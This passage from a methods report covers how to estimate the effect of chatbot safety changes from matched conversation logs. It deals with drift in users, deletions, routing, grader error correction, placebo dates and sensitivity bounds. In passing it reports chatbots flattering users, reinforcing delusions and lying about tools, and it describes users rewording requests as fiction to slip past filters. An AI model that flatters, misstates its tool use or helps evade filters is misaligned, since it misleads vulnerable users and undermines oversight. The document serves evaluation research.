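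Other events fall inside only one window. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16. Matching on topic removes the surplus of tax questions but not the greater urgency of questions asked the night before a deadline.

Seasonal changes also overlap with other kinds of drift. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. In its March report, Anthropic attributes part of the change to winter breaks and part to an influx of more casual users.

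### The rise in rated Claude conversations

The historical analysis by Sharma and colleagues most clearly shows the risk of matching on topic alone. They sampled 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, about 42,857 from each month between October 2024 and October 2025 and fewer from November. They applied the same classifiers and prompts to every month. One model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and for risk factors such as vulnerability.

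The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Vulnerability rose more than any other risk factor, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of conversations by November 2025. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs rose to about 1% of conversations in August, then fell partway back.

A shift in topics explains some of this. Conversations in the six riskiest areas, which include mental health and personal relationships, made up a growing share of the ratings, while software development's share fell. But the rates of potential distortion and of the risk factors also rose within the risky areas, which a shift in topics alone would not explain.

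Suppose a developer had introduced a safety change in June 2025 and matched conversations by topic. Each later conversation about relationships would have been compared with an earlier one on the same topic. The estimate would still have included the rise within that topic, so a useful change could have looked harmful. Finer topics would help only if they separated people by how vulnerable they were, but a sad person and a suicidal person can ask the same question about a breakup.

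Sharma and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in vulnerability. Users may have become more vulnerable, though the researchers think this unlikely because they would not expect a clear trend in the population. Users may have become more comfortable disclosing vulnerability, or the people who submit ratings may have changed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The rise also coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it happened gradually over several months, so the researchers doubt that the releases alone can explain it. They think several causes probably contributed and may have reinforced one another, for example if new models attracted different users or changed how people behaved.

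They suggest that better models give people fewer ordinary errors to complain about, so the remaining ratings contain a larger share of worrying conversations. Their monthly figures allow a rough check. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% of the total in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. If the only change had been fewer complaints about ordinary errors, the share of worrying conversations would have risen by a factor of 83.7/72.8, or about 15%. That could explain part of a gradual rise, but it explains the jump around June poorly, because the thumbs-up share barely moved between May (81.5%) and June (82.3%).

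Reports of harm from other chatbots cluster at about the same time. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts collected by a support group, 68% of them about ChatGPT and only 4% about Claude. In the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. This is weak evidence for a cause that was not specific to Claude, such as growing use of chatbots, because the reports are few and self-selected. The group only began collecting accounts in August 2025, which may have favoured recent cases. Changes to ChatGPT could also explain the timing. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

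### How much an unrecorded trait can distort the result

A simple formula shows how large the bias from one missing characteristic can be. Suppose some users have a trait that the logs don't record, such as being in crisis, and that it multiplies the risk of harm under the old system by g. Let p₀ be the share of conversations with the trait in the matched old set and p₁ the share in the new set. (These are shares of conversations, not the harm rates that the same symbols stood for in the sample-size formula.) If the old system's harm rate without the trait is r in both periods, its overall rate in the earlier period is

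(1 − p₀)r + p₀gr = r[1 + (g − 1)p₀].

In the later period, the old system's rate would have been r[1 + (g − 1)p₁]. Dividing the second rate by the first cancels r and gives the bias factor,

B = [1 + (g − 1)p₁] / [1 + (g − 1)p₀].

The observed ratio of harm rates is the true ratio multiplied by B. If people in crisis face ten times the usual risk and their share of conversations rises from 5% to 10%, B is 1.9/1.45, or 1.31. If a safety change cuts harm by 30%, the true ratio is 0.70, but the observed ratio is 0.70 × 1.31 = 0.92, which looks like a reduction of only about 8%.

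| Risk ratio g | Share with the trait, before → after | Bias factor | A true 30% fall appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 10% | 1.09 | a 24% fall |
| 10 | 1% → 2% | 1.08 | a 24% fall |
| 10 | 5% → 10% | 1.31 | an 8% fall |
| 100 | 1% → 2% | 1.50 | a 5% rise |
| 10 | 10% → 5% | 0.76 | a 47% fall |

A rare trait can seriously distort the comparison if it raises the risk of harm enough. But when the trait becomes more common, B is always smaller than p₁/p₀, so doubling the trait's prevalence can at most double the apparent harm rate. Sensitivity analysis uses the same reasoning in reverse to work out how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain a result.

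Matching on related characteristics reduces the bias. In the example with a factor of 1.31, suppose that half of the people in crisis say so in their opening message in both periods. Matching on that statement balances this group exactly and leaves an imbalance only among people who don't mention a crisis. The factor falls to 1.14, and the true 30% reduction appears as about 20%. This works because people in crisis are equally likely to disclose it in both periods, unlike in the earlier example of growing disclosure.

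### Users who leave or adapt

Some changes in users are reactions to the safety change itself. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that when ChatGPT began sending messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a more cautious model, many paying users were furious that they could not turn this off. Users of companion chatbots have made similar complaints. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of the companion app Character AI to the version in use at the time. Average ratings fell by more than 0.3 stars with some releases, and recurring complaints included content filters and censorship, as well as ads, login failures and technical faults.

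Neither source measures how many people left. Munira and Manikonda did not follow individuals, and an angry reviewer may keep using the app. A developer can count departures from its own records, and should, because losing even a modest number of high-risk users can distort a matched comparison. Suppose people in crisis, who face ten times the risk of other users, make up 10% of conversations before a new filter and 5% after it, because many have moved to another chatbot. If the logs don't record who was in crisis, B is 0.76, so a filter that did nothing for the people who stayed would appear to cut harm by 24%.

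Matching on users' earlier histories helps if those histories differ between users who left and users who stayed. Tracking everyone who was active when the change took effect, as recommended earlier for the denominator, also shows who left.

People who stay may change how they write. Someone who has learned that a direct question triggers the filter might ask for the same information as part of a story. The classifier then labels the request as fiction, and the analyst matches it with an old request for fiction that was probably harmless. If some of the disguised requests succeed, the matched controls contain too little harm and the safety change looks worse than it is. If the grader also misses the harm because of the story, the change looks better. Restricting the analysis to each user's first conversation after the change limits this problem, since few people will have had time to adapt,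 but it provides little evidence about the months that follow.

### Which conversations survive

Even if users stayed the same, the old logs might no longer represent them, because developers delete data after a fixed time, users delete conversations, and some users opt out of having theirs analysed. Sharma and colleagues could not go back a year using ordinary Claude conversations, because Anthropic keeps those for only a limited period. They had to use rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps for longer.

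Rated conversations are a poor substitute for ordinary ones for evaluating a safety change. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly, and that the rates in rated conversations should not be compared directly with those in general traffic. The safety change can also affect which conversations are rated, because people rate an answer after reading it. If the new system refuses more often and annoyed users respond with a thumbs down, selecting on ratings is another case of selecting on a consequence of the change.

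User deletions can bias the comparison because users have had more time to delete old conversations than new ones. Let s be the share of harmful conversations that survive until the analysis, divided by the share of harmless ones that survive. When harm is rare, the recorded harm rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by s. Suppose users have deleted 30% of the harmful conversations and 10% of the others from the old period, but only 6% and 2% from the new one. Then s is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for the old logs and 0.94/0.98 = 0.96 for the new ones, so the recorded rate rises by about 23% even if the true rate hasn't changed. Matching on opening messages can't correct this if users delete conversations because of what the chatbot said, since the opening messages of deleted and surviving conversations would look the same.

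Opting out of analysis does less harm if the same kinds of people opt out in both periods, though the estimate then describes only users who allow analysis, and they may differ from everyone else. A new privacy notice or default setting introduced between the two periods can bias the comparison by changing who opts out. For example, people who discuss their mental health might be the first to opt out, leaving their conversations only in the old logs. Keeping only users who allow analysis in both periods makes the groups more alike, but it requires a record of each user's earlier choice and excludes new users.

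Public collections of conversations don't easily avoid these limits. WildChat contains millions of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Karnam and colleagues point out that people may write differently when they know others will read their messages. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest users of Bing Copilot, and that much of the later data was automated prompts from templates.

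A developer can avoid most of the deletion problem by randomly sampling conversations before and after the safety change and grading each one at a fixed age, such as seven days after it ended. Users then have equal time to delete conversations in both periods. If the developer later improves its grader, it will need the text of the old sample to regrade it. It therefore needs permission to keep the conversations until the evaluation is finished, and any user who withdraws that permission removes a possible control.

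## Changes in the model, the product and the grader

Even if the same people asked the same questions before and after a safety change, the recorded harm rate could still rise or fall for other reasons. The developer may have changed other parts of the chatbot at about the same time, and the grader may make different mistakes on the new system's answers.

### What a version name leaves out

A log usually identifies the system by a model name, such as GPT-5. But the answer a user gets also depends on the system prompt, the notes the chatbot has stored about that user, the tools it can use, and any router or filter around the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) add that two systems with the same name can differ in their later training and in quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. Some of these change without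 a release. For example, a chatbot with memory accumulates notes on its regular users, so the same model may answer the same question differently in October than in June.

Routing can put two models in one conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI's router for sensitive conversations worked message by message and could switch temporarily to a reasoning model mid-chat. Willison (2025) reproduced his statement on September 28.

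Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared models using only conversations that a single model had served throughout. With a safety router in place, that rule would bias the comparison. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 GPT-4o conversations are sensitive, and harm occurs in 10% of those and 1% of the others, for an overall rate of 14.5 per 1,000. Once the router sends the sensitive messages to another model, GPT-4o serves only the other conversations from start to finish, and their harm rate is 10 per 1,000. GPT-4o therefore appears 31% safer even though it hasn't changed. Grouping conversations by date, regardless of which model answered, avoids this error.

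Kirgis and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's behaviour can vary under one model name. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, divided equally between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and between the ChatGPT website and the API, the interface that programmers use. OpenAI's documentation described the API version of GPT-5 they tested as the one "currently used in ChatGPT". Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or had pseudoscientific ideas. For the website tests, research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

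Two research assistants then graded every answer. They marked each instance of four negative behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four positive ones, such as pushing back and referring the user to help, and gave each a strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per answer:

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
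| Positive behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o's negative score was about 70% higher through the API than on the website, and its score for referring users to help was 40 times higher on the website than through the API. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, even with 14 conversations in each group. The gaps for GPT-5 were smaller and within the margin of error. A developer that tested a safety change through the API could therefore get a poor estimate of the change's effect on the website.

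The same interface also changed over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with results for the same 14 opening messages from mid-August, using a model to grade both. GPT-4o had barely changed. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but by October the positive behaviour was far more common, although the name of the API version had stayed the same. One possible cause of this change is OpenAI's safety update of October 3, since the name pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using. If so, an analyst who relied on the name would have missed the update. Fourteen scripted conversations with a simulated user can't show how ordinary conversations changed, but they do show that a system can change while its name stays the same.

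### The compound effect

As noted earlier, matched logs can show the effect of a whole release but not of one part of it. To see why, write the outcome of a conversation as Y(s, c), where s is 1 if the safety change is in force and c is 1 if the other alterations in the release are. The old logs contain Y(0, 0) and the new ones Y(1, 1). If everything else about the comparison is sound, matching estimates the compound effect,

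E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | D = 1],

which is the sum of two parts:

E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | D = 1] + E[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | D = 1].

The first part is the effect of the safety change alone, and the second is the effect of the other changes once the safety change is in place. We can't use the logs to separate the two, because no conversation had the safety change without the other changes.

There may not even be a single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a developer releases a new filter and a new model together:

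| System | Harmful conversations per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Old model, no filter | 100 |
| Old model with the filter | 60 |
| New model, no filter | 50 |
| New model with the filter | 35 |

The compound effect is 65 fewer harmful conversations. The filter prevents 40 harmful conversations on the old model but only 15 on the new one, because the new model already avoids many of the answers the filter would have blocked. Any figure for the filter's effect therefore needs to specify the model.

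The compound effect is still useful for decisions about the whole release. A regulator may only want to know whether users now get fewer harmful answers than they would have under the old product, and a developer deciding whether to reverse the release needs the same figure. The compound effect is much less useful for deciding which parts to keep, such as the break reminders in OpenAI's October 2025 release. It also does not show how well the new filter in the example would work in another product. A developer that publishes a compound effect should list everything that changed between the two windows, including changes that seem unrelated to safety.

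Narrower windows can sometimes separate the effects of changes that arrived on different days. OpenAI was testing its safety router by September 28, and the new model went live on October 3, so logs from the days between might isolate the router's effect. But that window is shorter than a week, so it would miss some days of the week, and the test may have reached only some users.

### Variation within a single deployment

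Harm rates may differ between two deployments mainly for reasons other than the model. A deployment here is the period in which one of two successive models was in service. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 series of reasoning models. The categories included unsafe help with self-harm, encouraging emotional reliance and lying about tools. The same graders labelled the final answer of each sampled conversation in all the deployments.

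For each category, the researchers compared how much the weekly rate varied within a deployment with how much it changed from one deployment to the next. They expressed each change as the larger rate divided by the smaller. They left out weeks with less than half the median sample, and they excluded GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its time in service. At the median, rates varied more within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, but the reverse was true above the 75th percentile, which represents the most variable categories.

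Williams and colleagues warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound this comparison. The weekly variation therefore doesn't show how much an unchanged system fluctuates. Some of it may come from changes in who was using the chatbot and for what. The safety router could also have contributed, because it began sending sensitive messages to reasoning models partway through GPT-5's deployment. Chance probably played a part too. The study lists about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14 weeks, so a category with 5 cases per 100,000 would average less than one case a week.

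Variation of this size makes modest before-and-after differences hard to interpret. The rate of unsafe answers about self-harm was 5.0 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 and 3.7 under GPT-5.4. This fall of about a quarter might reflect a better model, but two periods under the same model might also differ by that much. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 between the same two models, which is harder to attribute to ordinary variation.

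### A frozen grader with changing errors

Measurements can change even when the chatbot and its users stay the same. OpenAI cautions that its measurement tools evolve, so its future figures on sensitive conversations may not be directly comparable with past ones. In the deployment study, Williams and colleagues used recomputed GPT-5 figures for a set of difficult test prompts because the graders had changed since OpenAI first published that model's results.

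An analyst should therefore ignore any grades already in the logs and have the single blinded grader recommended earlier label both matched sets in random order. The grader's model version, instructions, settings and threshold should stay the same throughout. This takes some care if another company supplies the model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest's team fixes the version of the grading model where it can, and periodically relabels old samples to keep them comparable when policies change.

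A frozen grader can still make different errors on different systems. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this with AI coding agents, whose work can be checked by running the code. Three frozen graders judged 35 agents' attempts at the same 250 software problems. For all three, the errors depended on which agent had written the code, even after Li controlled for the task and whether the code worked. The graders were more likely to accept failed code from a more capable agent. In eight of 60 comparisons between an older and a newer version, the grader's results showed a clear improvement but the software tests did not.

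In a separate test with customer-service agents, one grader reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring did not count. In the earlier example of helpline numbers, a change of style made the grader more lenient, but such a change can also make a grader stricter. For example, if a new model asks people directly whether they are thinking of suicide, a grader could wrongly mark some of those questions as harmful.

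Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. If h is the true harm rate, then

recorded rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h).

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.5% and the grader's sensitivity is 80% both before and after a safety change, but the grader's specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.0% because the new model writes differently.

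| Per 100,000 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful and flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless but flagged | 498 | 995 |
| All flagged | 898 | 1,395 |
| Recorded harm rate | 0.90% | 1.40% |

Recorded harm rises by 55%, although the chatbot is as harmful as before. The increase is about ten times its standard error, so a significance test would not show that it is spurious. Even if the safety change had halved the true rate to 0.25%, the recorded rate would have risen to 1.20%.

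As in the helpline example, false alarms matter far more than missed harms when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. That is sensible for monitoring, but it means small changes in specificity can distort a before-and-after comparison.

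Grading only risky conversations reduces the problem. If all the harm in the example occurs in the riskiest 5% of conversations, the harm rate among them is 10%. The same fall in specificity would then raise the recorded rate from 8.45% to 8.90%, a relative increase of 5% instead of 55%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because risky conversations are also the hardest to grade.

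### Correcting the grader with human labels

To find out whether the grader's errors changed, the analyst needs human labels from both periods. The analyst draws a random sample from each matched set, mixes the two samples and removes the dates and model names. People then label the conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. Comparing their labels with the grader's gives an estimate of its sensitivity and specificity in each period, and rearranging the earlier equation gives the corrected rate:

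h = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists know this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for grading by language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. In the example, the estimator gives 0.5% for both periods. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the recorded rate, and in the example it is more than half.

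The formula still works when harm becomes more or less common, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled sample as in the conversations being corrected. Labelling only old conversations would save money, but using their error rates for both periods would give an estimated new harm rate of 1.13% in the example. The false increase would be 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.50 without correction, because the formula divides the uncorrected error by 0.795 (the old sensitivity plus the old specificity, minus 1).

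Both Li and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. When Li applied the grader's error rates on the old version of a coding agent to the new version, the average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions, where one was truly 4.8 points more accurate. One grader's raw results put that model 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided this false conclusion, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

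Li explains that regularly testing the grader on a fixed set of labelled old answers can detect a change in the grader, but not errors that the grader makes only on the new system's answers.

Even with labels from both periods, the correction is imprecise when harm is rare. Suppose the grader has read 100,000 conversations from after the change in the worked example, and people can label 10,000 of them. The table shows how precisely four methods would estimate the true rate of 0.50%:

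| Method | Approximate 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct the grader's rate with the formula | ±0.26 |
| Use the human labels alone | ±0.14 |
| Start from the human labels and adjust them using the grader | ±0.12 |
| Label every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest | ±0.08 |

The formula does worse than ignoring the grader, because a small error in the estimated specificity greatly changes the result. Lee and colleagues show that the correction has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. By their criterion, the formula would be the better choice in this example only if the grader's false-positive rate were below about 0.24%.

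The third method, prediction-powered inference, takes the harm rate among the human-labelled conversations and adjusts it according to whether the grader flagged a larger or smaller share of them than of the full set. Fiedler found that one version, PPI++, performed best of the methods he compared. It got the direction right in the biology comparison but overstated the gap.

The last method uses the grader only to decide which conversations people should check. They check all 1,395 flagged conversations, which removes the false alarms, and 8,605 of the others to estimate how much harm the grader missed. Each harmful conversation they find in the second group counts as about 11, because they read roughly one in 11 of that group. Because the final estimate comes from human labels, a change in the grader's errors affects the estimate's precision but doesn't bias it. Pinterest's system similarly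 samples content with higher risk scores more often and then reweights the results, which increased the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

Missed harms remain a problem when harm is much rarer than in the example. If people read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm, the true rate among them could still be as high as about 30 per 100,000. If the total rate is thought to be around 5 per 100,000, the grader could be missing several times more harm than it finds. The analyst then has to assume that the grader misses the same share of harms in both periods, or concentrate the human labels on unflagged conversations that look risky.

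Human labellers also make errors. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, each research assistant's scores correlated more closely with the model grader's than with the other assistant's. Hiding dates and model names helps, but labellers may still recognise the new model's style, and their errors could change with it, as a grader's can. If labellers wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless conversations as harmful, a true rate of 0.5% would look nearly twice as high. Having several people label each conversation independently and taking the majority view reduces careless mistakes but doesn't correct a misunderstanding they all share.

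## Checking a matched estimate for hidden drift

Human labels can correct the grader's errors but not other kinds of drift. An analyst can't measure that drift directly, but can check how much matched harm rates drifted at other times and whether rates that the safety change should not have affected also moved.

### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a date on which no safety change happened, analysed as if one had. For the comparison around October 3, 2025, the analyst might treat June 6 as the date of the change. The earlier window would run from May 2 to May 29 and the later one from June 6 to July 3. The analyst then selects conversations by the same rule, fits a new propensity score, matches again and gives both sets to the same grader. Dividing the later harm rate by the earlier one gives a placebo ratio. Apart from chance, any departure from 1 is drift that matching did not remove.

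The windows need the same length and gap as in the real comparison, because drift can build up over time. Both windows, including their follow-up, must also end before the real change, or the placebo estimate will include part of that change's effect. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) gives a similar warning about artificial cutoffs in studies that compare people just above and just below a threshold.

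That review also assumes that nothing else changes at the artificial cutoffs, which would make the test too easy to pass for chatbot logs. If the safety change shipped with a new interface, placebo dates without other changes will understate the drift to expect, so some should fall on ordinary product releases. None should fall on the dates of earlier safety changes.

A single placebo test that finds no effect is weak evidence against hidden drift. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) tested its estimate of the pandemic's effect on UK unemployment with one randomly chosen earlier date, found no effect, and took this as additional assurance. But a chatbot's harm rate could be steady in June and drift in October. The evidence is even weaker when harmful conversations are few. With 50 in each window, a placebo ratio of exactly 1 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.48.

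*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) addresses this problem with an equivalence test. The analyst assumes that there is drift and rejects that assumption only if the data rule out drift beyond a stated size. Ruling out drift of more than about 10% in either direction would require around 490 harmful conversations in each window, even if the measured ratio were exactly 1.

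### An estimate of 0.85 and an estimate of 0.35

Suppose eight placebo dates give ratios of 0.80, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97, 1.04, 1.10, 1.16 and 1.25, with about 500 harmful conversations in each window. Chance alone would put 95% of such ratios between 0.88 and 1.13, so most of this spread is drift.

A ratio of 0.85 in the real comparison would suggest that the safety change cut harm by 15%, but one of the eight placebo dates showed a larger fall with no safety change. Dividing 0.85 by the highest and lowest placebo ratios gives a range from 0.68 to 1.06, so the true effect could be anything from a 32% fall to a 6% rise, even before allowing for chance in the estimate.

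An estimate of 0.35 is much harder to explain by drift. The same calculation gives a range from 0.28 to 0.44, so harm would still have fallen by at least 56%. Drift could account for the whole result only if the worst fall among the placebos had happened between four and five times in a row. This is a simple version of a sensitivity analysis by Rambachan and Roth. It assumes that the size of past drift is a guide to drift around the real change, which is why *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) favours placebo estimates that mimic the real one.

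A significance test based on ranks would not distinguish a ratio of 0.35 from one just below 0.80. Either would be the lowest of nine, which happens by chance one time in nine, so both would get a p-value of 0.11, the smallest possible with eight placebos. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) had only six comparison units, so its p-value could not fall below 0.143. Adding seven placebo dates lowered the minimum to 0.071, but those dates were consecutive quarters with overlapping windows, so they provided less than seven independent pieces of evidence.

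A chatbot developer is also likely to have too few dates. Each comparison needs two four-week windows, a week between them and a week of follow-up, or ten weeks in total, so a year of logs has room for only five comparisons that don't overlap. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 would take 19 comparisons, or more than three and a half years of logs.

The formal test also assumes that the change was equally likely on any of the candidate dates. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) notes that this assumption is usually reasonable only within a short period. Even then, it may not hold if the developer acted because harm had just spiked. Harm often falls after a spike without any intervention, and placebo dates chosen without regard to spikes will understate that fall. Placebo dates that followed earlier spikes would make a fairer comparison.

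### Trends and the width of the window

Placebo ratios show how much harm rates usually drift, and a weekly series shows whether they were rising or falling just before the change. The analyst weights each week's conversations to match the mix in the new logs and plots the harm rate. Suppose the rate fell by 2% a week through August and September. The midpoints of the two windows are five weeks apart, so if that trend had continued, the ratio would have been about 0.90 without any safety change. An estimate of 0.85 would then leave a fall of only 6% to attribute to the safety change.

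A series that looks flat may still be drifting. With 125 harmful conversations a week, eight weeks of data give the weekly trend only to within about 2.7 percentage points either way, so a fall of 2% a week would usually go undetected.

Narrower windows leave less time for drift, but they also contain fewer harms. The table assumes the same 2% trend, 125 harmful conversations a week, a one-week gap and a safety change with no effect:

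| Width of each window | Weeks between midpoints | Apparent effect from drift | 95% margin from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 | −4% | ±25% |
| 4 weeks | 5 | −10% | ±12% |
| 12 weeks | 13 | −23% | ±7% |

The 12-week comparison is the most precise but also the most misleading. Running the analysis at several window widths can expose a trend like this one, because the apparent effect grows as the windows widen. If people gradually learned to evade the safeguard, the pattern would be the opposite, with the largest fall in the narrowest window. If both happen at once, they could offset each other and make the estimates look stable across all widths.

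### Drift that begins with the change

Both sides of every placebo comparison use a system without the safety change, so the comparison can't detect anything that started when the change did. In the earlier example of helpline numbers, the new system's style led the grader to record a sixth less harm although true harm was the same. All eight placebo ratios could be 1.00 and the estimate would still be wrong by a sixth. Placebo comparisons also can't detect the effects of users leaving because of a new filter, people in distress arriving because of press coverage of the launch, or anything else in the release.

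Negative control outcomes can catch some of this drift because the analyst measures them before and after the real date of the safety change. A negative control outcome is a rate that the suspected drift would affect but the safety change should not. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out both conditions for medical research.

Suppose a developer adds a filter that acts only on answers about self-harm. Harmful answers about eating disorders might serve as a negative control, because the filter leaves them alone, some of the same people in distress ask for them, and the same grader labels them. If harmful answers on both topics fell by 15%, the fall in those about self-harm would look like drift. Mistakes in tax advice would be a poor control because, although the filter does not affect them, they would not change with an influx of people in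 crisis.

A new model is harder to test in this way because it could affect almost any harm rate. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (2025), Núñez and Matthews recommend choosing a negative control outcome based on data showing that the treatment has a negligible effect on it, which is difficult for a new treatment. They also note that differences in detection tend to matter less for severe outcomes, while confounding probably matters more. For example, a grader's labels are more likely to shift on mild flattery than on instructions for suicide, but a change in the number of people in crisis would probably have more effect on how often those instructions appear. The negative control should therefore be about as severe as the harm under study.

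Bots and colleagues give three reasons why a negative control can miss bias in the main estimate. The control's estimate may be too imprecise, two biases may cancel, or the control may not share the main estimate's bias. The third reason would apply if the filter replaced harmful answers with a message that the grader misreads, because the error would affect only answers about self-harm and leave the eating-disorder rate unchanged. False alarms are also possible because, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold explain in *Negative controls* (2023), a negative control can be biased for a reason that does not apply to the main comparison.

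Whether a check finds drift can also depend on whether the analyst corrects for multiple testing. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* compared matched groups of patients identified by three definitions of breast cancer, with hip fracture and appendicitis as negative controls. Four of the 18 tests had p-values below 0.05, where independent tests would produce about one by chance. None was significant after a correction for multiple testing, but the researchers rightly warn that this does not rule out bias. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real drift easier to miss, which is usually the more serious mistake in a drift check.

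Researchers often omit the reasoning readers need to judge a negative control. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias they were addressing, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

With many negative controls, an analyst can estimate the usual size of the bias and allow for it. This method, empirical calibration, fits a normal distribution to the controls' log ratios and tests the main estimate against that distribution instead of zero. The original study used 37 controls for one question and 67 for another. A developer that tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, as Williams and colleagues did, would have at most 19 controls for a filter aimed at one of them.

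Suppose those 19 ratios centre on 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale after allowing for chance. The estimate of 0.85 comes from 500 harmful conversations in the old set and 425 in the new one. Its ordinary p-value is 0.014, but its calibrated p-value is about 0.5. An estimate of 0.35 would still be highly significant after calibration. Calibration reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and it helps only if the controls represent the biases in the main comparison.

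### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Sensitivity analysis runs the earlier bias-factor formula in reverse rather than looking for drift. It calculates how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the estimated effect, and two common versions measure that strength differently.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers Rosenbaum's bounds, a framework for matched studies that describes the hidden difference with one number, Γ. If two conversations have the same measured characteristics and nothing hidden distinguishes the periods, each is equally likely to be the new one. Γ is the largest factor by which a hidden trait could make their odds of being new differ. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden bias, and at Γ = 2 the conversation more prone to harm could have up to a two-thirds chance of being the old one.

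The test uses only pairs in which exactly one conversation was harmful. If the safety change had no effect, the old conversation would be the harmful one in at most Γ/(1 + Γ) of these pairs, apart from chance. The analyst raises Γ until the result is no longer significant. An estimate of 0.35 might come from 500 pairs with harm only in the old conversation and 175 with harm only in the new one, and it would stay significant up to a Γ of about 2.4. The estimate of 0.85, with 500 and 425 such pairs, would stay significant only up to about 1.03. These are worst-case figures because they allow the hidden trait to determine almost completely which conversation is harmful.

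The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced, limits the trait's link with harm as well as its link with the period. For a ratio R above 1,

E = R + √(R(R − 1)),

and for a ratio below 1 the analyst first replaces it with its reciprocal. For 0.85, R is 1.18 and E is about 1.6. For 0.35, R is 2.86 and E is about 5.2. As *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) explains, these strengths are over and above whatever the measured characteristics already capture.

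| | Estimate of 0.85 | Estimate of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations, old set and new set | 500 and 425 | 500 and 175 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.75 to 0.97 | 0.29 to 0.42 |
| Largest Γ at which the result stays significant | 1.03 | 2.4 |
| E-value for the estimate | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| E-value for the confidence limit nearer 1 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

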